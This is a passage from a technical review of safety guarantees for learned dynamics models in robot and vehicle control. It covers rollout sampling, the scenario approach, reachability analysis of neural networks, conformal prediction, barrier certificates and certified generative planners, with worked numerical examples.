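Repeated sampling can also go wrong when the model's distribution is correct at each individual step. Suppose a car's brakes differ from the model's best guess in a way that changes the car's speed by an extra b at each step, where b is fixed but unknown. The model's uncertainty about b has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. Since b doesn't change, the sampler should draw it once per rollout and reuse it at every step. The speed error after ten steps then has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second.

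If the sampler draws a new b at every step, high and low values partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the speed error is only 0.32 metres per second. The estimated chance that the car is going at least 0.8 metres per second faster than predicted is then 0.6%, when it should be 21%. Gusts of wind, by contrast, do change from step to step, so the sampler should draw them afresh each time.

The two variants of Chua and colleagues' method differ in the same way. One keeps the same network for each particle throughout a rollout, which corresponds to drawing b once, while the other switches networks at every step, which corresponds to redrawing b each time.

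*Confidence Regions for Simulations with Learned Probabilistic Models* (Lederer, Hao and Hirche) gives a sampling procedure for each of two kinds of model. If a finite list of parameters describes the model, the sampler draws the parameters once per rollout and redraws only the noise at each step. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty is about a whole function, so the sampler draws the function's value at each state the rollout reaches, keeping each draw consistent with the earlier ones.

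Krivec and Kocijan (2026), in *Sparse Simulation of Autoregressive Gaussian Processes*, note that the computation for fully consistent draws grows with the cube of the number of steps, because each draw must account for all the earlier ones, while for independent draws it grows only in proportion to the number of steps. They propose a compromise in which the sampler keeps a draw for use in later steps only if the model was still noticeably uncertain at that point. For one smooth function with 600 test points, this matched the accuracy of full consistency in 10% of the time. For very rough functions, the sampler had to keep nearly every draw and saved no time.

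Independent draws gave visibly wrong distributions in both synthetic examples. On Silverbox, a benchmark recorded from an electronic circuit, both methods had a typical error of 0.0030, but the nearly consistent simulation took 4,195 seconds and the independent one took 198. The model had almost 87,000 training samples, so little uncertainty about the function probably remained. A robot in an unfamiliar place has far less data. The Silverbox scores also measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether either method predicts rare failures correctly.

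### Sampling against the clock

Cheng and colleagues calculated how long a car would need to sample enough futures. Social GAN, a 2018 model that generates pedestrian paths, took about 0.05 seconds per prediction, so 100 million predictions would take about two months. This estimate is now too pessimistic, because processors are faster and can draw many trajectories at once.

The conclusion holds even if sampling is much faster. Drawing the 300 million trajectories needed for a limit of 10⁻⁸ would take 50 minutes at 100,000 per second, and 15 seconds at 20 million per second, which is a million times the speed in the original calculation. A planner that replans every tenth of a second would have to draw 3 billion trajectories per second for each plan it considers.

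Krivec and Kocijan ran their Silverbox simulation of about 40,500 steps on a laptop. At each method's average speed in that simulation, a 50-step plan would take about a quarter of a second with independent draws and five seconds with nearly consistent ones. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 5 metres in the first case and 100 metres in the second. An engineer may therefore have to choose between independent draws, which give the wrong distribution, and nearly consistent draws, which may arrive too late to use.

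If the car has time for only 1,000 rollouts, they can at best bound the failure probability at 0.3% per plan, which would allow about one violation an hour. Before the car goes on the road, an engineer can let the rollouts run for 50 minutes or even a week. Computing time therefore limits sampling mainly inside the car, and model error is the main limit in the laboratory.

### What sampling does well

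Sampling works with any model that a computer can run. It needs no formula for the distribution of future states, so it can handle a driver who will either brake or accelerate at an amber light. Its accuracy doesn't depend on how many numbers describe the state. If the model's failure rate is 1%, then 10,000 rollouts estimate it with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, whether the state has two numbers or two million. By contrast, a grid with ten points per number would need 100 points for a state of two numbers and 10²⁰ for a state of twenty.

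Sampling can also assess the safety of whole trajectories, whereas the guarantee of Polymenakos and colleagues applies to each step separately. The engineer calculates the share of rollouts that stay safe throughout.

Lederer and colleagues use this to find a safe region for a simulated pendulum balancing upright. They trained Gaussian processes on five short recordings, sampled 100 trajectories of 100 steps and chose a region that contained them all. By their theorem, if 3,765 sampled trajectories all stay inside the region, the real trajectory stays inside throughout with probability at least 95%. All 3,765 did, and a more careful calculation raised the bound to 97.1%. A method based on the Lipschitz constant, here 1.7, gave a much larger region that grew quickly with the horizon.

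The theorem's bound is conservative because it relies on an inequality that holds for any share of safe trajectories and doesn't use the fact that none failed. If the true failure rate were above 0.18%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,765 trajectories would be below 0.1%. Adding these two probabilities gives less than 0.3%, about a tenth of the 2.9% that Lederer and colleagues report.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the real pendulum behaves like a random draw from the model. Lederer and colleagues say this can be difficult to ensure in practice. More rollouts can't test the assumption, since they all come from the same model.

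Dai and colleagues object that models which add randomness at every stage of generation are hard to certify and trace. They prefer flow-based models, which draw random numbers once at the start and then follow a deterministic equation, so an auditor can replay the result. They present this as a design argument and don't claim that flows perform better. An engineer can also replay ordinary sampling by recording the seed, the number that determines the whole random sequence, and using software that repeats its arithmetic exactly.

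Their stronger argument is that a system's physical limits must hold along its whole path. In many planners, though, the denoising steps produce unfinished versions of the plan, not positions the robot passes through. If the finished plan respects a limit, it need not matter that an unfinished version broke it.

### Getting by with fewer draws

Importance sampling makes rare failures common in the simulation, then weights them to correct the estimate. Suppose a machine fails when a bell-shaped disturbance exceeds 5.6 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about 16 billion draws to estimate this probability to within 8%. If the engineer moves the centre of the bell curve to 5.6, about half of the draws are failures. The engineer then weights each failure by its probability density under the original curve divided by its density under the shifted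 one. With this method, a thousand draws are enough for the same accuracy.

However, the engineer has to know which disturbances cause failure. If the machine can also fail through a large disturbance in the opposite direction, the shifted draws will almost never include one, and the estimate will look precise while missing half of the risk. Importance sampling also doesn't correct errors in the model's tails. For the distracted driver, it would quickly produce a very accurate estimate of the model's probability, which is wrong by a factor of about 30,000.

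Adaptive Monte Carlo stops sampling once the answer is clear. *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) uses it to choose experiments on a fuel-injection system whose pressure must stay within a limit. The program draws rollouts in batches and checks after each batch whether the plan is clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Each check adds another chance of a wrong verdict, so the program divides its allowed error among the checks. The first check gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the shares keep shrinking so that the total never exceeds 100%. If the answer is still unclear after the maximum number of draws, the program treats the plan as unsafe.

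This saves the most draws on bad plans. Suppose the failure limit δ is 0.1% and the allowed chance of a wrong verdict is 5%. Under Tebbe and colleagues' formula, a plan that fails in a tenth of its rollouts can be rejected at the first check after about two dozen draws. A plan with no failures still needs about 7,000 draws, a number that grows in proportion to 1/δ, as in the 3/N rule.

To do better, they make use of a property of Gaussian processes. Scale the problem so that the predicted path is at 0 and the safety limit is at 1. Let m be the median, over many rollouts, of the worst value along the path, and let σ be the largest standard deviation at any point. Then

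chance of crossing the limit ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. With m = 0.25 and σ = 0.125, the limit is six standard deviations from the median and the bound is about one in a billion. The program has to estimate only the median, which takes far fewer draws than waiting for a failure. In a simulated task, this let it run up to 6.5 times as many experiments in the same time.

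The tail in this calculation comes entirely from assuming that the model is a Gaussian process. That assumption may be reasonable for fuel pressure, but Cheng and colleagues found Gaussian distributions unreliable for drivers on a motorway when δ is below 1%.

### The scenario approach

A planner that picks the best of many plans can't apply the 3/N rule to the winner, because it chose the plan using the same rollouts that are supposed to test it. The scenario approach allows for this. The planner draws N independent futures, called scenarios, and finds the best plan that is safe in all of them. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give a sufficient number of scenarios:

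N ≥ (2/δ) · (ln(1/β) + d)

Here δ is the largest acceptable chance that the plan fails in a new future, β is the chance that the sampled futures were so unrepresentative that the plan's failure chance exceeds δ, and d is the number of quantities the planner adjusts. Adjusting more quantities makes it easier to fit a plan to the particular futures sampled, so the planner needs more samples.

For a plan with ten adjustable numbers, a δ of 1% and a β of one in a million, about 4,800 scenarios are enough. Reducing β to one in ten billion raises this only to 6,600, but reducing δ to 10⁻⁸ with the original β raises it to nearly 5 billion. An engineer can therefore become almost certain of a modest safety claim by sampling relatively few extra scenarios, but a strong safety claim requires far more.

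Samari and colleagues describe the result as two nested layers of probability. With confidence 1 − β, the chance of failure is at most δ. The confidence can be extremely high even when δ is unacceptably large. They point out that the method can't exclude rare but critical violations, since a δ of zero would require infinitely many scenarios.

The theorem doesn't assume any particular distribution, but it requires the problem to be convex, meaning that a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. Steering around a pedestrian can violate this condition, because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be safe while the average of the two paths leads into the pedestrian. The planner would have to choose a side before using the formula.

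Cheng and colleagues applied the scenario approach to the highD data and got conservative bounds. About 5% of test trajectories left their regions, compared with the 14% the method allowed for. But the δ it could guarantee ranged from 2% to 41%, depending on how many similar trajectories the data contained.

The scenarios must also be independent, so overlapping ten-second clips of the same driver don't count as separate samples. Samari and colleagues note that collecting a new trajectory for every sample is slow and expensive on a real system. They therefore consider the approach best suited to simulators, which can produce as many independent runs as needed. If the simulator is a learned model, the guarantee covers only futures drawn from that model.

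## Guarantees for multi-step prediction and control

An engineer can calculate a region that contains the future states and check that it includes no dangerous ones, instead of counting failures among sampled rollouts. Such a proof may cover one step or a whole run, and may apply to the real machine or only to a model of it.

### Why the second step is already hard

A Gaussian process predicts a bell curve for the next state only when the current state is known. After the first step, each possible state has its own bell curve of next states, so the distribution after two steps is a mixture of all these curves, which generally has no closed-form formula.

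The usual shortcut is moment matching, which replaces the mixture with a single bell curve that has the same mean and variance, and uses that curve as the input to the next step. Polymenakos and colleagues found this almost exact when the true distribution stays close to a bell curve, then built a system for which it fails. The state is a single number that never changes if its absolute value is 1 or more. Otherwise, each step raises the absolute value to the fourth power and keeps the sign, so 0.5 becomes about 0.06 and the state quickly approaches zero.

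If the state starts at random around zero with a variance of 0.6, the largest that Polymenakos and colleagues tried, about 20% of trajectories start more than 1 away from zero and stay there. With the exact rule for this system, moment matching gives a standard deviation of 0.77 at the start, then 0.67, 0.54, 0.37, 0.15 and 0.005 over the next five steps. At each step, it replaces the predicted distribution with a bell curve, which moves some of the stuck trajectories back towards the middle, where the next step pulls them to zero. The final prediction puts the state within about 0.01 of zero with 95% probability, although a fifth of the trajectories are still more than 1 away. Polymenakos and colleagues saw the same false certainty in a Gaussian process trained on data from this system.

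### A tube around the prediction

Their own method puts a box around the predicted state at each step, and together the boxes form a tube. A trajectory can miss the next box because it has already left the present one, or because it jumps out from inside. Let r be a limit on the chance that it has already left, and q a limit on the chance that the model sends any point of the present box outside the next one. Then

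chance of missing the next box ≤ r + (1 − r)·q

Because q covers the worst point in the box, the calculation doesn't need the shape of the distribution. The program picks the smallest next box that keeps the total failure probability below the allowed limit. The risk r carries over to every later step, so the early boxes can't account for all of the allowed probability.

Polymenakos and colleagues tested this on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. They trained the model on 500 random actions and calculated a 90% tube for a fixed plan of five actions.

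| Time step | Margin for position | Margin for velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.405 |
| 6 | 0.225 | 0.595 |

The position margin grows by about 60% per step, and the velocity margin roughly doubles. At the last step the predicted velocity is −0.05, which is smaller in magnitude than its margin, so the tube no longer shows which way the car is moving. Of 1,000 simulated runs, 91.6% stayed inside the tube.

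Feedback can make the tube narrower. For a slightly unstable system with one state variable, the margin grew from 0.165 to 0.186 over five steps without control and shrank to 0.163 with a stabilising controller. In a nonlinear system with a trained controller, the margin for one of the two state variables fell from 0.165 to 0.005. The bound can also be too loose to show that a system converges. In another example, one state variable converges to zero, but its margin stayed at 0.165.

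The guarantee still holds only per step, and only if the real system behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process. Simulations support this assumption for one car and one plan, but are not part of the proof. Polymenakos and colleagues leave model error to future work. They note that an earlier method by Torsten Koller and colleagues bounds this error, but with constants that are very difficult to compute in practice.

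### Reachable sets for neural networks

Engineers often ask for a worst-case, non-probabilistic guarantee for a neural network. The reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, given its uncertainties. Calculating it exactly is usually too hard, so verification tools calculate a larger set that contains it, such as a box with a lower and upper limit for each state variable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which bounds one step and uses the result as the input for the next. If no box contains an unsafe state, no trajectory of the model can reach one at any step up to the horizon.

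Enclosing the possible states in an upright box at every step introduces its own compounding error. Suppose each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. An upright square of possible states stays the same size as it rotates, but after one step the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. Boxing the result at every step makes the sides 32 times as long after 10 steps and about 1,000 times as long after 20. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) identifies this "wrapping effect" as the reason early combinations of network verifiers and reachability tools lost accuracy so quickly.

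The alternative is to treat several steps as one large network and bound its output directly. In the wheel example, eight turns of 45 degrees bring every point back to where it started, so a direct calculation over eight steps returns the original square. Boxes computed one step at a time are looser because a box records the range of each number but not which values occur together. The box's corners therefore include states that no trajectory reaches, and the next step carries those states forward.

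*One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) proves that the direct calculation is at least as tight as the step-by-step one for a broad class of verifiers, including any that solves an optimisation problem with separate constraints for each layer. It also gives a counterexample outside this class, where the step-by-step boxes for a simulated oscillator were tighter than the direct ones. The verifier in that example pushes linear bounds forward through the network.

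The direct calculation still accumulates some error inside the network. A ReLU, a common building block, passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. An exact verifier has to consider both cases for every unit whose input could be positive or negative, so the number of combinations can double with each such unit. A faster verifier allows any output inside a triangle that contains both cases on the graph of output against input. If the input lies between −1 and 1, the true output for an input of 0 is 0, but the triangle allows up to 0.5, and every layer adds error of this kind.

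Chen and colleagues compared the direct and step-by-step calculations on a network trained to imitate a cartpole and its controller in steps of 0.05 seconds. The direct calculation gave informative boxes for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, while the step-by-step boxes became far too large within 8 steps. For those 8 steps, the direct calculation took 161.3 seconds of solver time and the step-by-step calculation took 3.1 seconds. They also tested a second model, which had a learned controller and disturbances, using a faster but looser verifier. There, the boxes from both approaches were too large to use after three steps.

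Chen and colleagues conclude that an engineer should analyse as many steps together as time and memory allow. They also find that the gap narrows if each set has more sides than a box. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) analyses a few steps at once and repeats the process, which is more conservative than analysing every step in a single calculation but often more tractable. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does the same for controllers that work from images. Jumping several steps at a time could miss a collision in between, so the method also calculates the reachable set for each intermediate step.

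Recent tools are designed to keep the accuracy of the direct calculation with less computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) first makes a quick pass with boxes, which gives a rough range for every number in the network. A second pass then bounds each state with linear formulas in the starting state and the disturbances. These formulas preserve the connections between numbers, and between time steps, that boxes lose. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles motion in continuous time. It alternates between bounding the controller's output and following the motion until the next command. Both stages represent their results as polynomials plus an error margin, so neither has to reduce the other's result to a box.

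Even with a larger computer, these proofs cover only the learned model, not the physical system. The network of Chen and colleagues only approximates a cartpole, so the real cartpole's state could lie outside every box. The proof would cover the real cartpole if the engineer had a reliable bound on the network's one-step error and included it as a disturbance.

### Trusted regions for learned dynamics

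One way to limit the model's error at states outside the data is to bound how quickly the error can change from one state to another. Craig Knuth, Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson did this in 2021. If the error at a recorded state is 0.01 and changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, the error at a distance of 0.1 is at most 0.03. The states close enough to the data form a trusted region, and the planner only accepts paths inside it.

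The real machine must also stay near the planned path, so the method looks for plans that a feedback controller can follow despite the model error. If feedback shrinks any deviation by a fifth at each step and the model error stays below 0.03, the deviation never exceeds 0.15, however long the run. This is the standard bound for compounding error with L = 0.8.

The guarantee covers the real system, so it is stronger than a proof about the model alone. But it depends on the largest rate at which the model's error changes, which is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate this rate from samples, so the guarantee holds only with the probability that the estimate is high enough. If the samples don't include a patch of ice, the estimate may be far too low there. The method also needs at least as many control inputs as state variables, which excludes an ordinary car, though the same group later relaxed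 this requirement.

### Conformal prediction for whole trajectories

Mao and colleagues used conformal prediction for groups of safety predictions. It can also set how far a planner stays from a pedestrian whose forecast may be wrong.

Suppose the planner forecasts 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the pedestrian may leave the margins in at most 5% of runs. The engineer has 399 recorded walks, each with a forecast. One approach sets a separate margin for each step and divides the 5% equally, which allows a 0.25% chance of a miss per step. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the 20 chances, or 5%. With 399 recordings, the margin at each step must be the largest error recorded at that step. With fewer recordings, the method can't set a finite margin. Lars Lindemann and colleagues used this method to plan robot motion in 2023.

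The other approach gives each walk a single score. The engineer divides the error at each step by a scale fixed in advance, such as the time elapsed, and takes the largest result. The margin at each step is the 380th smallest of the 399 scores, multiplied by the scale at that step. For a limit of 5%, 19 recordings would be enough to set a finite margin.

The single score's advantage over the per-step method depends on how correlated the errors at different steps are. If each forecast gets the pedestrian's speed wrong by a constant amount, the errors at all 20 steps rise and fall together. If that speed error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, the per-step method gives a margin of about 0.6 metres after two seconds, while the single score gives about 0.4. If the errors at different steps were independent, the two methods would give almost the same margins.

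The guarantee covers the whole run and does not require a correct model. It assumes exchangeability, which means the new walk is as likely as any recorded one to have the highest score, the second highest and so on. The 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings. For a particular set of 399, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about one percentage point. The smallest limit the method can certify is about one divided by the number of recordings, so a limit of 10⁻⁸ would require about 100 million recorded walks.

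### When the controller changes what it predicts

Exchangeability can fail as soon as the planner uses the margins. Suppose engineers recorded the walks around a cautious robot that stayed two metres from everyone. The new margins let it pass at half a metre, and now people stop or step aside, which they rarely did in the recordings. The engineers could record new walks around the new controller, but the margins computed from those walks would change the controller again.

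*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) makes the simplifying assumption that the hazard moves independently of the robot, so one set of recordings is valid for any controller. The assumption is reasonable for a machine that sweeps across a workspace on a fixed schedule, but doubtful for a pedestrian.

Omid Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proposed in 2025 to limit how much each change of controller can affect other people's movements, and to enlarge the margin accordingly. The difficult part is justifying the size of that effect. If a new controller can shift a pedestrian by at most 5 cm from where they would have been under the old one, and the forecast stays the same, adding 5 cm to the margin keeps the old guarantee.

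Another repair is to adjust the margin during operation. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2021, and Anushri Dixit and colleagues applied it to motion planning in 2023. The margin grows after each forecast that misses and shrinks slightly after each one that doesn't. In the long run, the share of misses approaches the chosen rate even if people's behaviour changes. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the misses may cluster in the most difficult minutes, and increasing the margin after a collision can't prevent that collision.

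### Barrier certificates from samples

A barrier certificate replaces the tube with one function of the state. For a car approaching a wall, the function could be the distance that would remain after full braking. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so 60 metres from the wall the function equals 10. Suppose the engineer can show that the function is zero or negative in every unsafe state, and that no step reduces a positive value by more than a tenth. The value is then at least 9 after one step and 8.1 after two, and it never reaches zero, so the engineer can prove that a run of any length is safe by analysing a single step.

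This fails if a rare gust of wind can reduce the function by more than a tenth. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, therefore work with probabilities. They assume the engineer knows the system's equations and has independent samples of the disturbances, but doesn't know their distribution. They look for a function that satisfies the barrier condition at every state for every sampled disturbance. The states where this function is positive form the certified region.

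Their most general result covers one step from a state fixed in advance. With confidence 1 − β, the system stays in the certified region at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. The result can't be applied again at the next state or the ones after it.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible states and 1,000 equally likely sets of samples. Each set produces a certificate that is wrong at exactly one state, a different one for each set. For any state chosen before the samples are drawn, the certificate is right at that state with 99.9% confidence. But every certificate is wrong at some state, and the system may move to that state. Wu and colleagues warn that several earlier papers take a bound that holds for one fixed choice and apply it to a certificate selected from the data, a step that needs further justification.

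A guarantee for several steps needs one certificate that works at all states at once. Wu and colleagues obtain this with the scenario approach, for functions that are linear in their m adjustable numbers. They count a disturbance as bad if it breaks the barrier condition at any state at all, and show that with confidence 1 − β, the total probability of bad disturbances is at most δ. From anywhere in the certified region, each step is then safe with probability at least 1 − δ, so

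chance of staying in the region for k steps ≥ (1 − δ)^k

With the settings from the earlier planning example, this takes about 4,800 samples, compared with about 49,000 for the one-step result. But a δ of 1% per step guarantees only a 61% chance of staying safe over 50 steps. Raising that chance to 99% requires a δ of 0.02% per step and about 240,000 samples.

The certified region may also be very small or even empty, because the function has to satisfy the condition for every sampled disturbance, however unusual. A less strict version uses a function that is high in unsafe states and requires only that it rise by at most λ per step on average. If the starting value is 0.02 and λ is 0.001, classical theory gives at least a 93% chance of staying safe for 50 steps, assuming the disturbance distribution is known. With sampled disturbances, Wu and colleagues prove only the one-step version for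 general nonlinear systems, although they can extend it to several steps for systems made of linear pieces.

All of these results depend on correct equations. If the equations come from a neural network, the certificate applies to the network's model of the system and may not hold for the real system. Persistent disturbances, such as a steady crosswind, also violate the assumption that each step's disturbance is independent of the previous one.

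### Certified plans from a generative model

A planner can also use a generative model only to propose actions and rely on a separate check for the guarantee. In 2025, Francesco Giacomarra and colleagues did this check in advance, using network verification to search the random inputs of generative planners for regions where every input produces a plan that meets a stated rule. If a planner draws only from those regions, its plans always meet the rule, but a robot that can't follow a plan exactly may still break the rule.

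Moroncelli and Roveda instead check actions during operation, without changing the parameters of the diffusion policy that proposes them. At each decision the policy proposes eight chunks of actions, and a checker predicts the robot's motion for each chunk and for the braking or holding manoeuvre that would follow. The checker reduces the predicted clearance by one margin for errors in the robot's predicted position and another for errors in the obstacle forecast. A chunk passes if enough clearance remains at every step. A learned critic, which estimates the chance of completing the task, then chooses among the chunks that passed. If none passes, the robot uses a fallback, such as a corrected version of a proposed chunk.

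The critic can't make a certified step unsafe, however wrong it is, because it is only given chunks that have passed the check. This part of the guarantee assumes that the prediction errors for the obstacle and the robot both stay within their margins. Moroncelli and Roveda set the obstacle's margin by conformal prediction, with one score per episode. The probability of a violation at any time in a run is then at most the chosen rate plus the probability that the robot's own prediction error uses up the remaining clearance. They don't calibrate that second probability, and a chunk that failed the check may have no clearance left.

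They compared this with a conventional safety filter, which changes an action only as much as needed to pass the safety check. The table shows how often a simulated arm moved a can to its target without breaking a constraint that was absent from its training, over 200 episodes per constraint. "Rank first" means taking the chunk that the critic scores highest and then correcting it with the filter.

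| Constraint | Policy alone | Filter | Rank first | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 34% | 61% | 89% | 89% |
| Fast obstacle | 28% | 49% | 81% | 85% |
| Limit on effort | 0% | 37% | 46% | 70% |
| Ceiling and wall | 8% | 47% | 72% | 79% |
| Pillar | 17% | 53% | 86% | 86% |

The policy alone broke the constraint in up to 73.5% of episodes, the filter in at most 2.5% and the new method in at most 0.5%. Most of the improvement in completed tasks came from the critic. Without it, choosing among certified chunks did no better than the filter for most constraints. It did much better only for the limit on effort, where the filter has to change the action a great deal. The filter's completion rate there is somewhat low because it applied a stricter cap. On a related set of effort limits, with the same cap, the filter completed 46% of tasks, compared with 71% when choosing among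 certified chunks.

Drawing more samples could make the method worse. The success rate fell by 10 percentage points with 32 chunks instead of eight, because with more chunks to score, the critic is more likely to overrate a poor one. This is another case of model exploitation, but here the check keeps the mistake from becoming a safety violation.

### Dead ends and fallbacks

A certified chunk can still leave the robot in a state with no good continuation. If a fifth of the chunks a policy proposes would pass certification, at least one of eight samples will pass 83% of the time. Over 20 decisions, the robot would need its fallback about three times. If an obstacle blocks the policy's usual route, the robot might need the fallback at every decision.

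On a simulated wheeled robot with one of two routes blocked, the basic method reached the goal safely in 81% of episodes and stopped short in 15%. Moroncelli and Roveda then added a forecast of whether the policy would still find certified chunks over the next eight decisions. Success rose to 99%, but each decision took 10 to 50 times as long. A network trained on past runs to make this forecast without the extra simulation reached 95%.

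In a quadcopter simulation, the conventional filter always kept the quadcopter out of a forbidden zone, but its changes to the thrust caused a crash in 56% of episodes. The certificate covered only entry into the zone, so it did not rule out crashes elsewhere. The basic method succeeded in 68% of episodes, and the version that looked further ahead succeeded in 93%.

The remaining violations mostly involved the fallback. In a second arm task with a learned motion predictor, every episode with a violation had used a fallback that failed the check. None of the 554 episodes that used only certified chunks had a violation, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% per episode at 95% confidence. In tests with a simulated pedestrian who ignored the robot, all 50 contacts came after the robot had stopped, a case the certificate doesn't cover. All the tests were simulations.

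### A sampling controller that becomes more cautious

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, still use the sampling planner to choose actions, but make it more cautious when its model predicts poorly. Their controller averages random action sequences, giving more weight to those for which a deterministic model predicts a lower cost. After every step, it compares the predicted state with the measured one. The controller becomes more cautious as the running average of this difference, the residual, grows.

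As the residual grows, the controller treats obstacles as larger, raises the penalty for approaching them and samples less varied actions. It also raises the temperature, which makes the plans' weights more even and so limits the damage when the model ranks the plans wrongly. If two plans have predicted costs of 10 and 12, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second at a temperature of 1, but only 1.65 times at a temperature of 4.

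Yoon and Kim tested it on a simulated vehicle that responded much more slowly than its model predicted, and on a simulated two-joint arm with wrong masses, slow motors and noisy sensors. Each figure is an average over 50 trials.

| | Vehicle, ordinary | Vehicle, cautious | Arm, ordinary | Arm, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 64% | 94% | 56% | 96% |
| Steps in violation | 4.16 | 0.62 | 3.08 | 0.10 |
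| Steps to the goal | 233 | 249 | 101 | 26 |

With the cautious controller, the vehicle took 7% more time and followed a slightly longer path. The arm was both faster and safer with it, perhaps because the ordinary controller kept following plans that only worked in the model. The method needs no more computation than ordinary sampling control.

The theory behind it is weaker than these results suggest. It bounds the chance that the real state is unsafe at the end of the planning horizon, so it doesn't cover a collision halfway through. It also assumes that the model's error won't grow during the horizon, which is false for a car about to drive onto ice. Yoon and Kim then multiply this bound by a factor based on how little weight the controller gives to unsafe rollouts. They don't show why that factor, which describes the model, should further reduce the real chance of a violation.

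The theorem's margin is also much larger than the experiment's. The theorem's margin comes from the standard bound for compounding error, summed over the vehicle's 40 planned steps. Even if the system didn't amplify errors, the formula would multiply the residual by at least 200, so a residual of 1 cm would require a margin of at least 2 metres. In the experiment, the margin equalled the residual, up to a maximum of 1 metre. The vehicle's goal was 1 metre from the edge of the obstacle, so the theorem's margin would have put the goal off limits.
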